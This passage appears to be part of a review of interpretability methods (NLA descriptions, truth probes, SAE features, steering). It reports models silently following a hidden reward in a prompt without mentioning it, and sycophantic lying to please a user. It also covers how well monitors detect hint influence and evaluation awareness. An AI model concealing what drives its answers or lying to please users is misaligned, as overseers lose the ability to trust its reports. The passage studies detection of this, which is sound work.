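Identifying the conversation was fairly easy. For Qwen, all but one of the monitors that used the activation or its description had gains of 58 to 74%. The exception was a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, which learned almost nothing from the descriptions. Discriminating between an account and its close rivals was much harder:

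| Evidence for Qwen2.5-7B | Monitor | Gain, original wording | Gain, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Language model | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA description | Language model | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA description | The NLA's own reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation | Linear probe | 17.3% | 4.9% |

As a monitor, the reconstructor turns the description and every account into activations, then selects the account closest to the description. Its gain nearly vanished when Denamganaï reworded the true account but not the rival accounts, so it had mostly been responding to the wording. The probe's gain also stopped being statistically significant, but the language model's remained significant, which suggests that the descriptions contain a small amount of usable detail. Gemma's descriptions contained more, with gains of about 25% in both conditions.

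The result for the transcript is near-perfect partly because a judge reading the same transcript had already rejected the rivals. However, even the small text-comparison model gained 63% from the transcript, so the differences were not subtle.

Private codes don't explain the poor results for descriptions. On the Qwen descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did about as well as Qwen's own. On the Gemma descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's with the original wording, but 18 fewer after paraphrasing. The model that writes Gemma's descriptions and the one that reads them may share some conventions, but both NLAs failed to separate true accounts from close rivals.

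The same language model gained at most 7% from logit-lens readings and 19% from the answers of an Activation Oracle for Gemma. The 19% may understate what oracles can do, because Denamganaï gave the oracle a generic request and an activation from a layer it had not been trained on.

### Did a hint cause the answer?

Denamganaï also proved that, for facts the transcript settles, a description cannot contain more information than the activation, and the activation cannot contain more than the transcript. People can read the transcript without an NLA, so an NLA is useful for oversight only if it helps with facts the transcript does not settle.

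Denamganaï therefore tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint caused a model's answer. The models gave single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, with and without one of four kinds of hint. In one example, Qwen answers B without a hint but switches to D when the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours D. In the matching control, the professor favours B and the model keeps its answer. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the suggested letter, so only the run without a hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

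A monitor could score well here by knowing the subject of the questions, without any information about the model. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints often pointed to the right one. A monitor that called a hint effective whenever it was wrong would score 0.82 on one of the two question sets. Denamganaï therefore also scored cases where every hint was wrong.

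Monitors reading descriptions or activations gained at most 8% on either model. Yet a linear probe trained for this task separated the two kinds of prompt, scoring 0.73 and 0.72 on the two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Denamganaï read only the activation just before the answer, so descriptions of activations from earlier in the prompt might have mentioned the hint.

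Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. The model saw 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA's description of the square and guessed whether the square had caused the mistake. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps and did not clearly improve when the NLA received activations from more layers and positions.

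Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this for two other models, where the information was present in the activations but missing from the description. An NLA's training doesn't particularly reward the verbalizer for including it.

Descriptions can still reveal information that is missing from a model's answers. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They worded each question in 32 ways, and with almost every wording the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of activations from the text than when given the text itself. The correct answers came from records about the authors and books, so this evidence doesn't depend on reconstruction. Claude Opus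 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may be limited to weaker models.

### Can better training remove the false claims?

Lek and colleagues found another reason why reconstruction can fail to reward an informative description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, with length 1. The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). If the reconstructor must give a single answer of length 1, its lowest expected squared error is

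2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here the error is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer gets no reward for writing it.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its description helps across many noise levels.

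Flow-NLA made fewer claims that the text contradicted or failed to support than ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves. The share of such claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Accuracy in using the descriptions to answer questions about the text changed by less than one percentage point. The descriptions were slightly less useful for predicting how two of the three models would respond to a user.

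This is an improvement, but most claims still lacked support. The swap of "calm" and "angry" also remains possible in principle, because a reconstructor that removes noise can undo a swap as well as any other reconstructor can.

Dingeto instead changed the target model's training, adding linear predictors that had to recover chosen facts from the model's activations, with the correct answers supplied from outside. In the template texts, NLAs trained on the resulting models described those facts correctly and developed no private codes. The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, where only 44 to 46% of the verbalizer's claims about the chosen content were true. But the extra training made those claims easier to check with a separate probe, which ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. The method covers only facts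 that someone has chosen and labelled in advance.

### Agreement among several models

Asking several models to explain a feature might help if one model can't reliably check its own names. *DECODE*, a visual tool, takes this approach with 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B. Three models from different companies (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each explained every feature. The tool splits the explanations into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and computes a consensus score. If each model gives one phrase, the score is 1 when all three agree, 1/3 when two agree and 0 when none do.

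Agreement is good evidence only if the models would rarely make the same mistake. These models probably learned from much of the same web text, and all of them inferred their explanations from texts that activate the feature. They could all miss the same restriction, such as a feature activating on "stop" only when "don't" comes before it. The designers acknowledge that consensus may reflect shared biases, so they also test each explanation in three ways. But Llama performs two of those tests, and the designers did not measure how often the three explainers are wrong together.

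Three interpretability researchers used *DECODE* for about two hours each. They inspected a small sample of features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. All three concluded that only about half of the features had good explanations. In the largest group of failures, 43 to 46% of all features, the activating texts had no clear pattern. On 233 features that at least one researcher had labelled by hand, rules based only on scores recognised 10% of these patternless features and approved the explanations of 58%. The researchers and their classifiers recognised between 67 and 87%.

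The comparison is itself circular, because its reference answers came from one of the designers, who consulted labels and reasons written by Claude Opus 4.8. A single researcher also did little better than the rules on a score that combined all five categories, at 0.37 to 0.41 compared with 0.36. The score reached 0.62 when the designers pooled all three researchers' judgements.

Consensus could also mislead the people it was meant to help. One researcher usually read the models' shared phrases before the example texts, and later reversed three judgements. For one feature, the shared phrase was "missing". The researcher searched the texts for that word, found few matches and rejected the explanation. The researcher later noticed that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted".

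Models that examine one feature at a time cannot detect some problems, no matter how many models are used. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation fitted its own feature, so the arbitrary division became obvious only when a researcher compared the two.

### Comparing names with published explanations

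Explanations published by human experts seem to provide a check from outside the loop. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested this check on an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent ran experiments to work out what individual parts of a model do, mostly attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with those from six earlier analyses. The agent did fairly well, but overall no better than Claude did when given experimental results in a single request.

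The agent was not always wrong when it disagreed with an expert. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent could not confirm this consistently. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The original name may describe how the head behaves on the task the earlier researchers studied, but it is misleading as a general name.

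Agreement between the agent and the experts was also hard to interpret, because Claude had memorised at least one of the published analyses. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and their roles. GPT-5 also recalled parts of this analysis. For another task, Claude could guess an explanation close to the published one. The agent may therefore match the experts because the underlying model memorised their paper.

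To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the experimental results for the memorised task. Accuracy barely changed until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply, so the agent was using the experiments as well as anything it remembered.

The researchers also tried a check that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Groups of heads chosen by experts did better on this test than random groups in all five tasks they tried, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. The test can show that certain heads belong together, but not what to call the group, because exchanging the names of two groups would change no result, just as exchanging "calm" and "angry" doesn't change reconstruction.

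### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLA descriptions to generate hypotheses and then testing them in other ways, rather than treating a good reconstruction as proof. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the main case studies follow this advice. In one, Claude ignored a rigged tool's result and repeated its earlier answer. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude was using a stored answer, and this was supported by a separate method that traces how internal features contribute to an output. Evidence of this kind can justify believing a particular description, whatever its reconstruction score.

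Šekrst and Geld object that such tests are hardest to find where NLAs would be most valuable. For example, the evidence that a model suspects it is being tested is only indirect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic, or steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, the descriptions mentioned testing more or less often, as expected. These results are evidence that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. That state might represent a belief about being tested, or only that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark.

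The descriptions can still be useful despite this objection, since even a false hypothesis can lead researchers to a useful experiment. Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until an experiment supports it. Part of the check could be automated. A researcher would edit the explanatory claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts.

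## What does text labelled by people settle, and what does it leave open?

Labelled text can reveal that the names "calm" and "angry" have been swapped, an error that reconstruction scores miss. If people have marked which customers are angry, a direction with the two names reversed will misclassify almost every message. Labelled text can therefore support the claim that an activation contains information about a property. It supports the claim that a direction is specific to that property only as far as the texts separate the property from its confounds. It can't show that the model uses the information. Labels also tie the name's meaning to the judgement of whoever supplied them, which may differ from what a reader of the name expects.

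### From labels to a direction

Researchers record an activation for each labelled text, often at the last token. In symbols, the difference of means is

d = h̄₊ − h̄₋

where h̄₊ is the average activation for texts with the property and h̄₋ the average for texts without it. For a linear probe, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define the probability that a statement is true as

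p = σ(w·(h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where μ is the average of all the training activations and w is a list of weights. Training adjusts w until p is high for true statements and low for false ones, and w is then the "truth direction". With w = (0.6, 0.8), the true toy statement at (3, 1) would get a probability of 0.57 and the false one at (0, −1) a probability of 0.04.

It is also possible to look for truth without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimise

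(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises the probe for giving both statements 50%. The method assumes that few properties other than truth behave so consistently under negation. However, a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as one that gives 0.1 and 0.9, so a few labels would be needed to determine which end of the direction means "true".

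The statements in a pair also differ in that one contains "Yes" and the other "No", and the method has to remove this obvious difference before it can be used to find truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference might not reflect knowledge either.

### What a confound does to the direction

Suppose that activations have the form

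h = c·v_c + k·v_k

where v_c and v_k have length 1 and lie at right angles. Let c be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and let k measure how famous the place in the statement is. If k averages 0.9 in the true statements and 0.1 in the false ones, the difference of means is

d = (1 − 0)v_c + (0.9 − 0.1)v_k = v_c + 0.8v_k

Its cosine with v_c is 1/√(1 + 0.8²), or about 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the researchers balance the statements so that k averages 0.5 in both groups, the second term disappears and the cosine becomes 1.

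Collecting more statements with the same imbalance would leave the cosine at 0.78. Testing on similar statements would not reveal the tilt either, because the tilted direction separates the two groups by 1.28 on average and the correct one by only 1.

Reversing the confound reveals the error. Suppose fame has twice as large an effect on the activations, so that k averages 1.8 in the true training statements and 0.2 in the false ones. The difference of means is now v_c + 1.6v_k. If the true statements in a new set are about obscure places and the false ones are about famous places, a typical true statement scores 1 + 1.6 × 0.2 = 1.32 and a typical false one scores 1.6 × 1.8 = 2.88, so the "truth" direction ranks false statements above true ones.

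### Truth directions and the word "not"

Early truth probes failed in a similar way. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to separate true from false statements using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers did not work on negated versions of the statements. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that models have a general truth direction and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not".

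A probe meant to find truth could instead learn a direction that tracks only whether the city and country in a statement belong together. "Paris is in France" is true, and its city and country belong together. "Paris is not in Australia" is also true, but its city and country don't. Such a direction would classify every plain statement correctly and misclassify every negated one.

Poulis and colleagues looked for this reversal at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0.

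At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more than the one that reverses, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements there. The reports may therefore conflict partly because the groups studied different layers.

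In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. They tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar for a truth direction because 0.5 is chance level.

### How far does a truth direction transfer?

A probe trained on simpler statements can fail on harder ones even when the model knows all the relevant facts. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations for the longer lists therefore contained usable information about truth, but not along the direction that worked for the short ones.

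The wording around a statement also affects which truth direction is found. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth directions were almost at right angles to those found without the question. The question also made some probes more general. A probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC on the simpler city statements of 0.96 without the question and 1.00 with it.

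In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect five kinds of truth: truth by definition, facts about the world, logical truth, truth within a fictional story, and truth in an ethical sense ("I told the jury the correct information"). Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others.

The same probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on two kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

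For the other kind of lie, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted a true statement as a lie because it broke the user's expectation. This reverses the labels, so a direction for literal truth should score near 0 on this test, while a direction for honesty in the researchers' sense should score near 1. A score of about 0.55 is far from both values, so it doesn't support either name.

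A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction may exist despite the failed transfer. But this probe's labels combine "false", "changed to please the user" and "contrary to expectations", and a direction that predicts all three need not correspond to a single concept in the model. Ying and colleagues suggest that the direction may be a sum of narrower ones.

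They could also use the angles between probes to predict which ones would transfer. Ordinary cosines accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer, which rose to 98% when they gave less weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. This illustrates Yao and colleagues' point that comparing directions requires choosing how to measure length and angle.

### Baselines for a probe's score

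A probe can score highly because the answer is already obvious from the words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this by training simple classifiers on features of the text, such as short sequences of letters or words, without using the model at all. Their score is the floor. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and the probe's normalised score is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

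Denamganaï's measure of a monitor's gain has the same form, with a ceiling of 1. Garg also uses 1 for most published probes, because the real ceiling is unknown.

The floor reached 0.97 to 0.99 on two datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* whose statements compare the sizes of two numbers, so a successful probe on these is almost no evidence about the model. The floor is far lower when the test wording differs from the training wording. Text classifiers trained on the number statements scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published truth probes scored 0.97. The normalised score is therefore (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.94. This is strong evidence that the activations contain something about truth that simple patterns in the wording do not explain.

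Other well-known probes do less well. Researchers had reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's text classifiers reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, which were role-played to reveal those attributes. The model may still represent its users, but these scores don't show whether it does.

Another danger is that the probe learns the task by itself. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test for this by giving each word an arbitrary label. For example, every "cat" might be labelled 3 and every "run" labelled 1. If a probe can learn these labels nearly as well as real parts of speech, its success on the real labels may be mostly memorisation.

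A third baseline replaces the trained model with a random one. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. To guard against similar mistakes with language models, Méloux and colleagues run the same probe on B copies of the network with random weights and calculate

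p = (1 + n)/(B + 1)

where n is the number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

A probe for whether film reviews were positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but at no layer were its results statistically distinguishable from those on random networks. For parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only in the middle layers. A probe can do well on a random network because the network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and a word like "awful" reveals a lot about a review. The sentiment probe therefore gives no clear evidence that training added information about sentiment, but this doesn't show that BERT lacks such information.

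What a comparison with a randomised network measures depends on which parts are randomised. In a test on the coordinates of places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160m and randomised only its later blocks. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The figure fell to about 38% after the random blocks and rose slightly above 45% after the trained ones. Most of the geographic information was therefore already in the word vectors, and the comparison isolates what the rest of the network contributed.

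### Labelled directions compared with SAE features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares labelled directions with SAE features on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from existing machine-written names for SAE features, and each had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The detection score in the table is an AUROC. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. A zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

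| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with its existing name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | – |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The low detection score for SAE features could reflect poor features or poor names. Using labels to choose the feature closed most of the gap, which suggests that much of the problem was in matching names to features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic names miss more abstract concepts. Word counts also did nearly as well as the best method. The difference of means covers only about a third of the distance between the word-count score and a perfect score of 1.

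The methods ranked very differently on detection and steering. The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but was less than half as good at steering. Ying and colleagues found something similar when they steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general truth direction reduced it. A direction can therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't rely on it.

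In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried naming SAE features with labels from people. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where writers tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how much of each post a feature was active on, matched features to tags and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as *AxBench* reports for LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, but prompting still scored higher.

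This result shows that some SAE features steer much better than the average in *AxBench*, but it doesn't show that human names caused the improvement. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original machine-written names, so part of the improvement came from choosing better features.

### What remains after removing a direction

Researchers sometimes remove a direction to find out whether a model needs it. They subtract the activation's projection onto the direction:

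h′ = h − (h·v)v

Deleting a direction may leave plenty of information about the property. In the four toy statements, the rule "true if the first entry is above 2.5" was always right. Deleting the first entry leaves the second, which is 1 and 5 for the true statements and −1 for both false ones, so the rule "true if the second entry is above 0" is also always right.

Removing the difference of means, (0.6, 0.8), is more thorough. Along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), the true statements are at 1.8 and 1.0 and the false ones at 0.6 and 2.2. Both groups now average 1.4, and no single cut-off separates them. But the rule "true if between 0.8 and 2" still classifies all four correctly, and a later layer could compute such a rule.

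Ying and colleagues trained a probe for truth on all their datasets, removed its direction from a real model's activations and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave five directions at right angles to one another, all of which predicted truth well across the datasets. After removing the directions shared by several kinds of truth, they still found directions that worked for one kind but were close to guessing on the others.

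If a model's behaviour doesn't change when researchers remove "the truth direction", the model may therefore be using another truth direction. A change in behaviour is also hard to interpret if the removed direction includes a confound, such as fame in the earlier example.

### Whose labels?

People may leave out labels that would have been correct. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of a post about applying for a PhD that briefly mentions Europe but has no "Europe" tag. A feature that responds to Europe would appear to make a mistake on this post. They expected such omissions to be more common than irrelevant tags and adjusted their matching score to favour features that are active on a large share of a post.

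Annotators can also disagree about what a word means. Suppose 100 messages are split equally among insults with swearing, insults without it, friendly messages with swearing and friendly messages without it. Let v_c be the direction for insults and v_k the direction for swearing. One annotator calls only the insults "rude", so the difference of means is v_c.

A second annotator also counts friendly swearing as rude. Two thirds of this annotator's 75 rude messages are insults and two thirds contain swearing, while the other 25 messages contain neither. The difference of means for these labels is ⅔v_c + ⅔v_k, and its cosine with the first annotator's direction is about 0.71. Both annotators understood the messages correctly, but their different uses of "rude" produce different directions. If researchers kept only the majority's labels, they would find one direction and lose the evidence of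 disagreement.

Random labelling errors do less harm. If an annotator mislabels 10% of the messages in each group at random, the difference of means becomes 20% shorter on average but still points in the same direction.

Many labelled datasets now come largely from language models. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts expressing each concept, while the counterexamples in the training set were ordinary responses from the Gemma models. A probe could therefore learn GPT-4o-mini's style along with the concept. Simple word counts also succeed, which suggests that the texts do contain such clues. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the true and false statements that Ying and colleagues used. The researchers removed poor or ambiguous statements by hand but acknowledge that subtle biases may remain.

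Model-written labels bring back the risk of self-referential error, more for some properties than for others. Anyone can check whether a shape has three sides, so a wrong label is easy to correct. It is harder to check whether a paragraph "expresses" an abstract concept. In *AxBench*, language models named the concepts, wrote the examples and rated the steered text. Jørgensen and Hansen asked Danish undergraduates to rate steered texts as a check on the model judge. The students gave somewhat higher ratings on some scales, but the trial was too small to show whether the model judge is biased towards particular steering methods.

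## What can behaviour, the model's or people's, say about a direction?

Labelled text can show that an activation contains information about a property, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the direction's name would suggest. As another check, they can compare the arrangement of a model's directions with how people rate words or judge their similarity.

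### Replacing Texas with California

Claude Haiku 3.5 completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the whole answer, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on this question. The researchers found features that were active on the prompt and named them "Texas". They found a matching "California" group by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

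This is stronger evidence than deleting the Texas features would be. Deleting almost anything important could make the model answer incorrectly, but damage alone is unlikely to make it answer with the capital of California. The researchers also chose the names before they ran the test, so the result could have counted against the names.

The swap does not rule out every other name. Features that meant "the answer is Austin" would pass the same test if the researchers replaced them with features that meant "the answer is Sacramento". Researchers could tell the two names apart by repeating the swap with a question about the state's largest city, which should change "Houston" to "Los Angeles" if the features represent the state. In the original experiment, suppressing a separate group of features, for saying the name of a capital, made the model complete the phrase with something other than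 a capital, so the state and the task seem to have separate features.

Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for testing an explanation, because the test does not rely on the explanation being right. They note that the features belong to a second network that researchers trained to imitate Claude, and that this network may not compute its answers the way Claude does. However, the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself, and a very inaccurate imitation would probably have predicted changes that did not occur. The method is also slow, and Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it took a few hours of work for a prompt of only tens of words.

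### Editing a description

With a natural language autoencoder, a researcher can set up an intervention by rewriting a sentence. In the rabbit-to-mouse test, which worked about half the time, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally rhymes with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the difference Δ between the two reconstructions to change the model's activation h at the line break only:

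h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α is the size of the change as a fraction of the activation's length. When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the two most common endings and appeared about equally often. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. The test that changed "reward" to "penalty" avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the code and almost always an even one with it, and it never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited several descriptions of the activation at the end of the code and averaged the resulting vectors. Adding this average vector made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did,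 and every answer was still a number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's "latent belief about the situation", which came before its choice of number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit into the model, and the model then responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. Both readings are compatible with the vector meaning something like "penalty", but they differ over whether the experiment found a belief the model already had or gave it a new message.

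Subtracting "reward" might only have removed the information about the reward, so that the model followed the user's request and gave odd numbers, as it does when no reward is present. The random vectors rule out general damage, but they don't rule out this still simpler explanation. A version of the experiment in which the user asks for any number would help test it. Removing the reward information should then restore the model's usual mix of odd and even numbers, while a real "penalty" should still push it towards odd ones.

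### Testing for a state that nobody can observe

In both experiments, the researchers knew what the prompt contained. They have no such reference for evaluation awareness, a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check whether the NLA's descriptions changed with the conditions.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader model then looked for references to a test. If it found one in any of the 50 descriptions, the researchers counted the whole transcript as showing awareness of a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

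They made three comparisons:

1. **Tests against ordinary use.** On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as aware, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
2. **Steering.** The researchers subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matched prompt saying that the model was undergoing testing. Adding the difference made descriptions mention tests more often on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it made them do so less often.
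3. **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The steering result is partly circular. The researchers built the vector from a prompt about testing, so a description that mentions testing may only reflect what they put in. The result shows that the NLA can detect such content, but not that the same content is there when nobody adds it.

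The other two comparisons use activations that the model produced without steering. They face the difficulty Šekrst and Geld raised: a state that tracks artificial-looking prompts would behave in the same way. Rewriting the chemistry question removed both the exam format and any reason to suspect a test. Researchers could separate the two by using a real student's homework question that happens to be in the format of a benchmark.

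The percentages are also hard to interpret, because a single description out of 50 decides the result. Suppose that each description has a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. The share of transcripts that count as aware is then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

If the chance rises to 1%, the share rises to about 40%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything. The measure can also miss awareness that is plain from the text. In a scenario that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, Claude wrote about being in a test more often than the descriptions mentioned it. Even descriptions of tokens next to those remarks did not mention a test.

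### What a model reports and what it chooses

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, argue that observed behaviour is a better basis for naming directions than a model's self-reports. Many studies of "personality" in language models collect self-reports with questionnaires written for people, but the answers depend on the wording and the order of the options, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated. Self-reports are weak evidence even for people, whose reports and behaviour typically correlate at between 0 and 0.20 when both measure the same trait.

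Liu and colleagues prompted a language model to generate 3,200 scenarios about 20 patterns of behaviour. In one, about thirty spice jars lie jumbled in a kitchen cabinet, and the model must choose between rummaging for what it needs and arranging the jars alphabetically. Other scenarios ask it for everyday advice, for advice about a task, or to carry out a task. A model's score for a pattern is the percentage of scenarios in which it picks one of the two options. Scores from two random halves of the scenarios had an average correlation of 0.93, so they are reproducible. They also depend on the setting, since profiles from different settings had an average correlation of 0.76.

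The behavioural scores differed from the same models' questionnaire scores by 22.7 points out of 100 on average. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, which models often reported doing but rarely did in the scenarios. These gaps somewhat overstate the conflict, because the two scales measure different things. A model that rates itself in the middle of a tidiness scale scores 50. If it picks the tidy option in 73% of scenarios, the gap is 23 points, but the model has not contradicted itself. The percentage also depends on how attractive the untidy option is.

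In three of the four settings, the "behaviour" is a statement about what the model would do or recommend in a hypothetical situation, such as the one with the spice jars. The model acts on its choice only in the task setting.

Liu and colleagues used a separate set of scenarios to find a direction, which they call a behavioural mode axis, for each pattern. For each of the two options, a language model wrote an action and a private reason for preferring it. The axis is the difference of means between the texts for the low option, such as leaving things untidy, and those for the high option. The researchers made one version from the reasons and another from the actions, and the average cosine between the two was only 0.37.

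Averaged over seven models and all 20 patterns, the models chose the low option 21% of the time without steering, 83% with the axis from reasons added and 10% with it subtracted.

The axes from actions could also change the models' choices, but the models then tended to give different reasons. In a scenario about unpacking groceries, both axes made Llama-3.1-8B leave the food in its bags. The model explained that this felt "more spontaneous and flexible" with the axis from reasons, and that it was "not really in the mood" with the axis from actions. Liu and colleagues conclude that only the axis from reasons represents a preference for improvising, and that the axis from actions also contains a dismissive style.

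This evidence is weaker than the evidence about choices, because a stated reason is a self-report. The first axis came from texts that gave this kind of reason, so the model may be repeating such reasons without having chosen because of them. The explanations do show that the two axes have different effects, even when they lead to the same choice.

### Emotion directions in Claude

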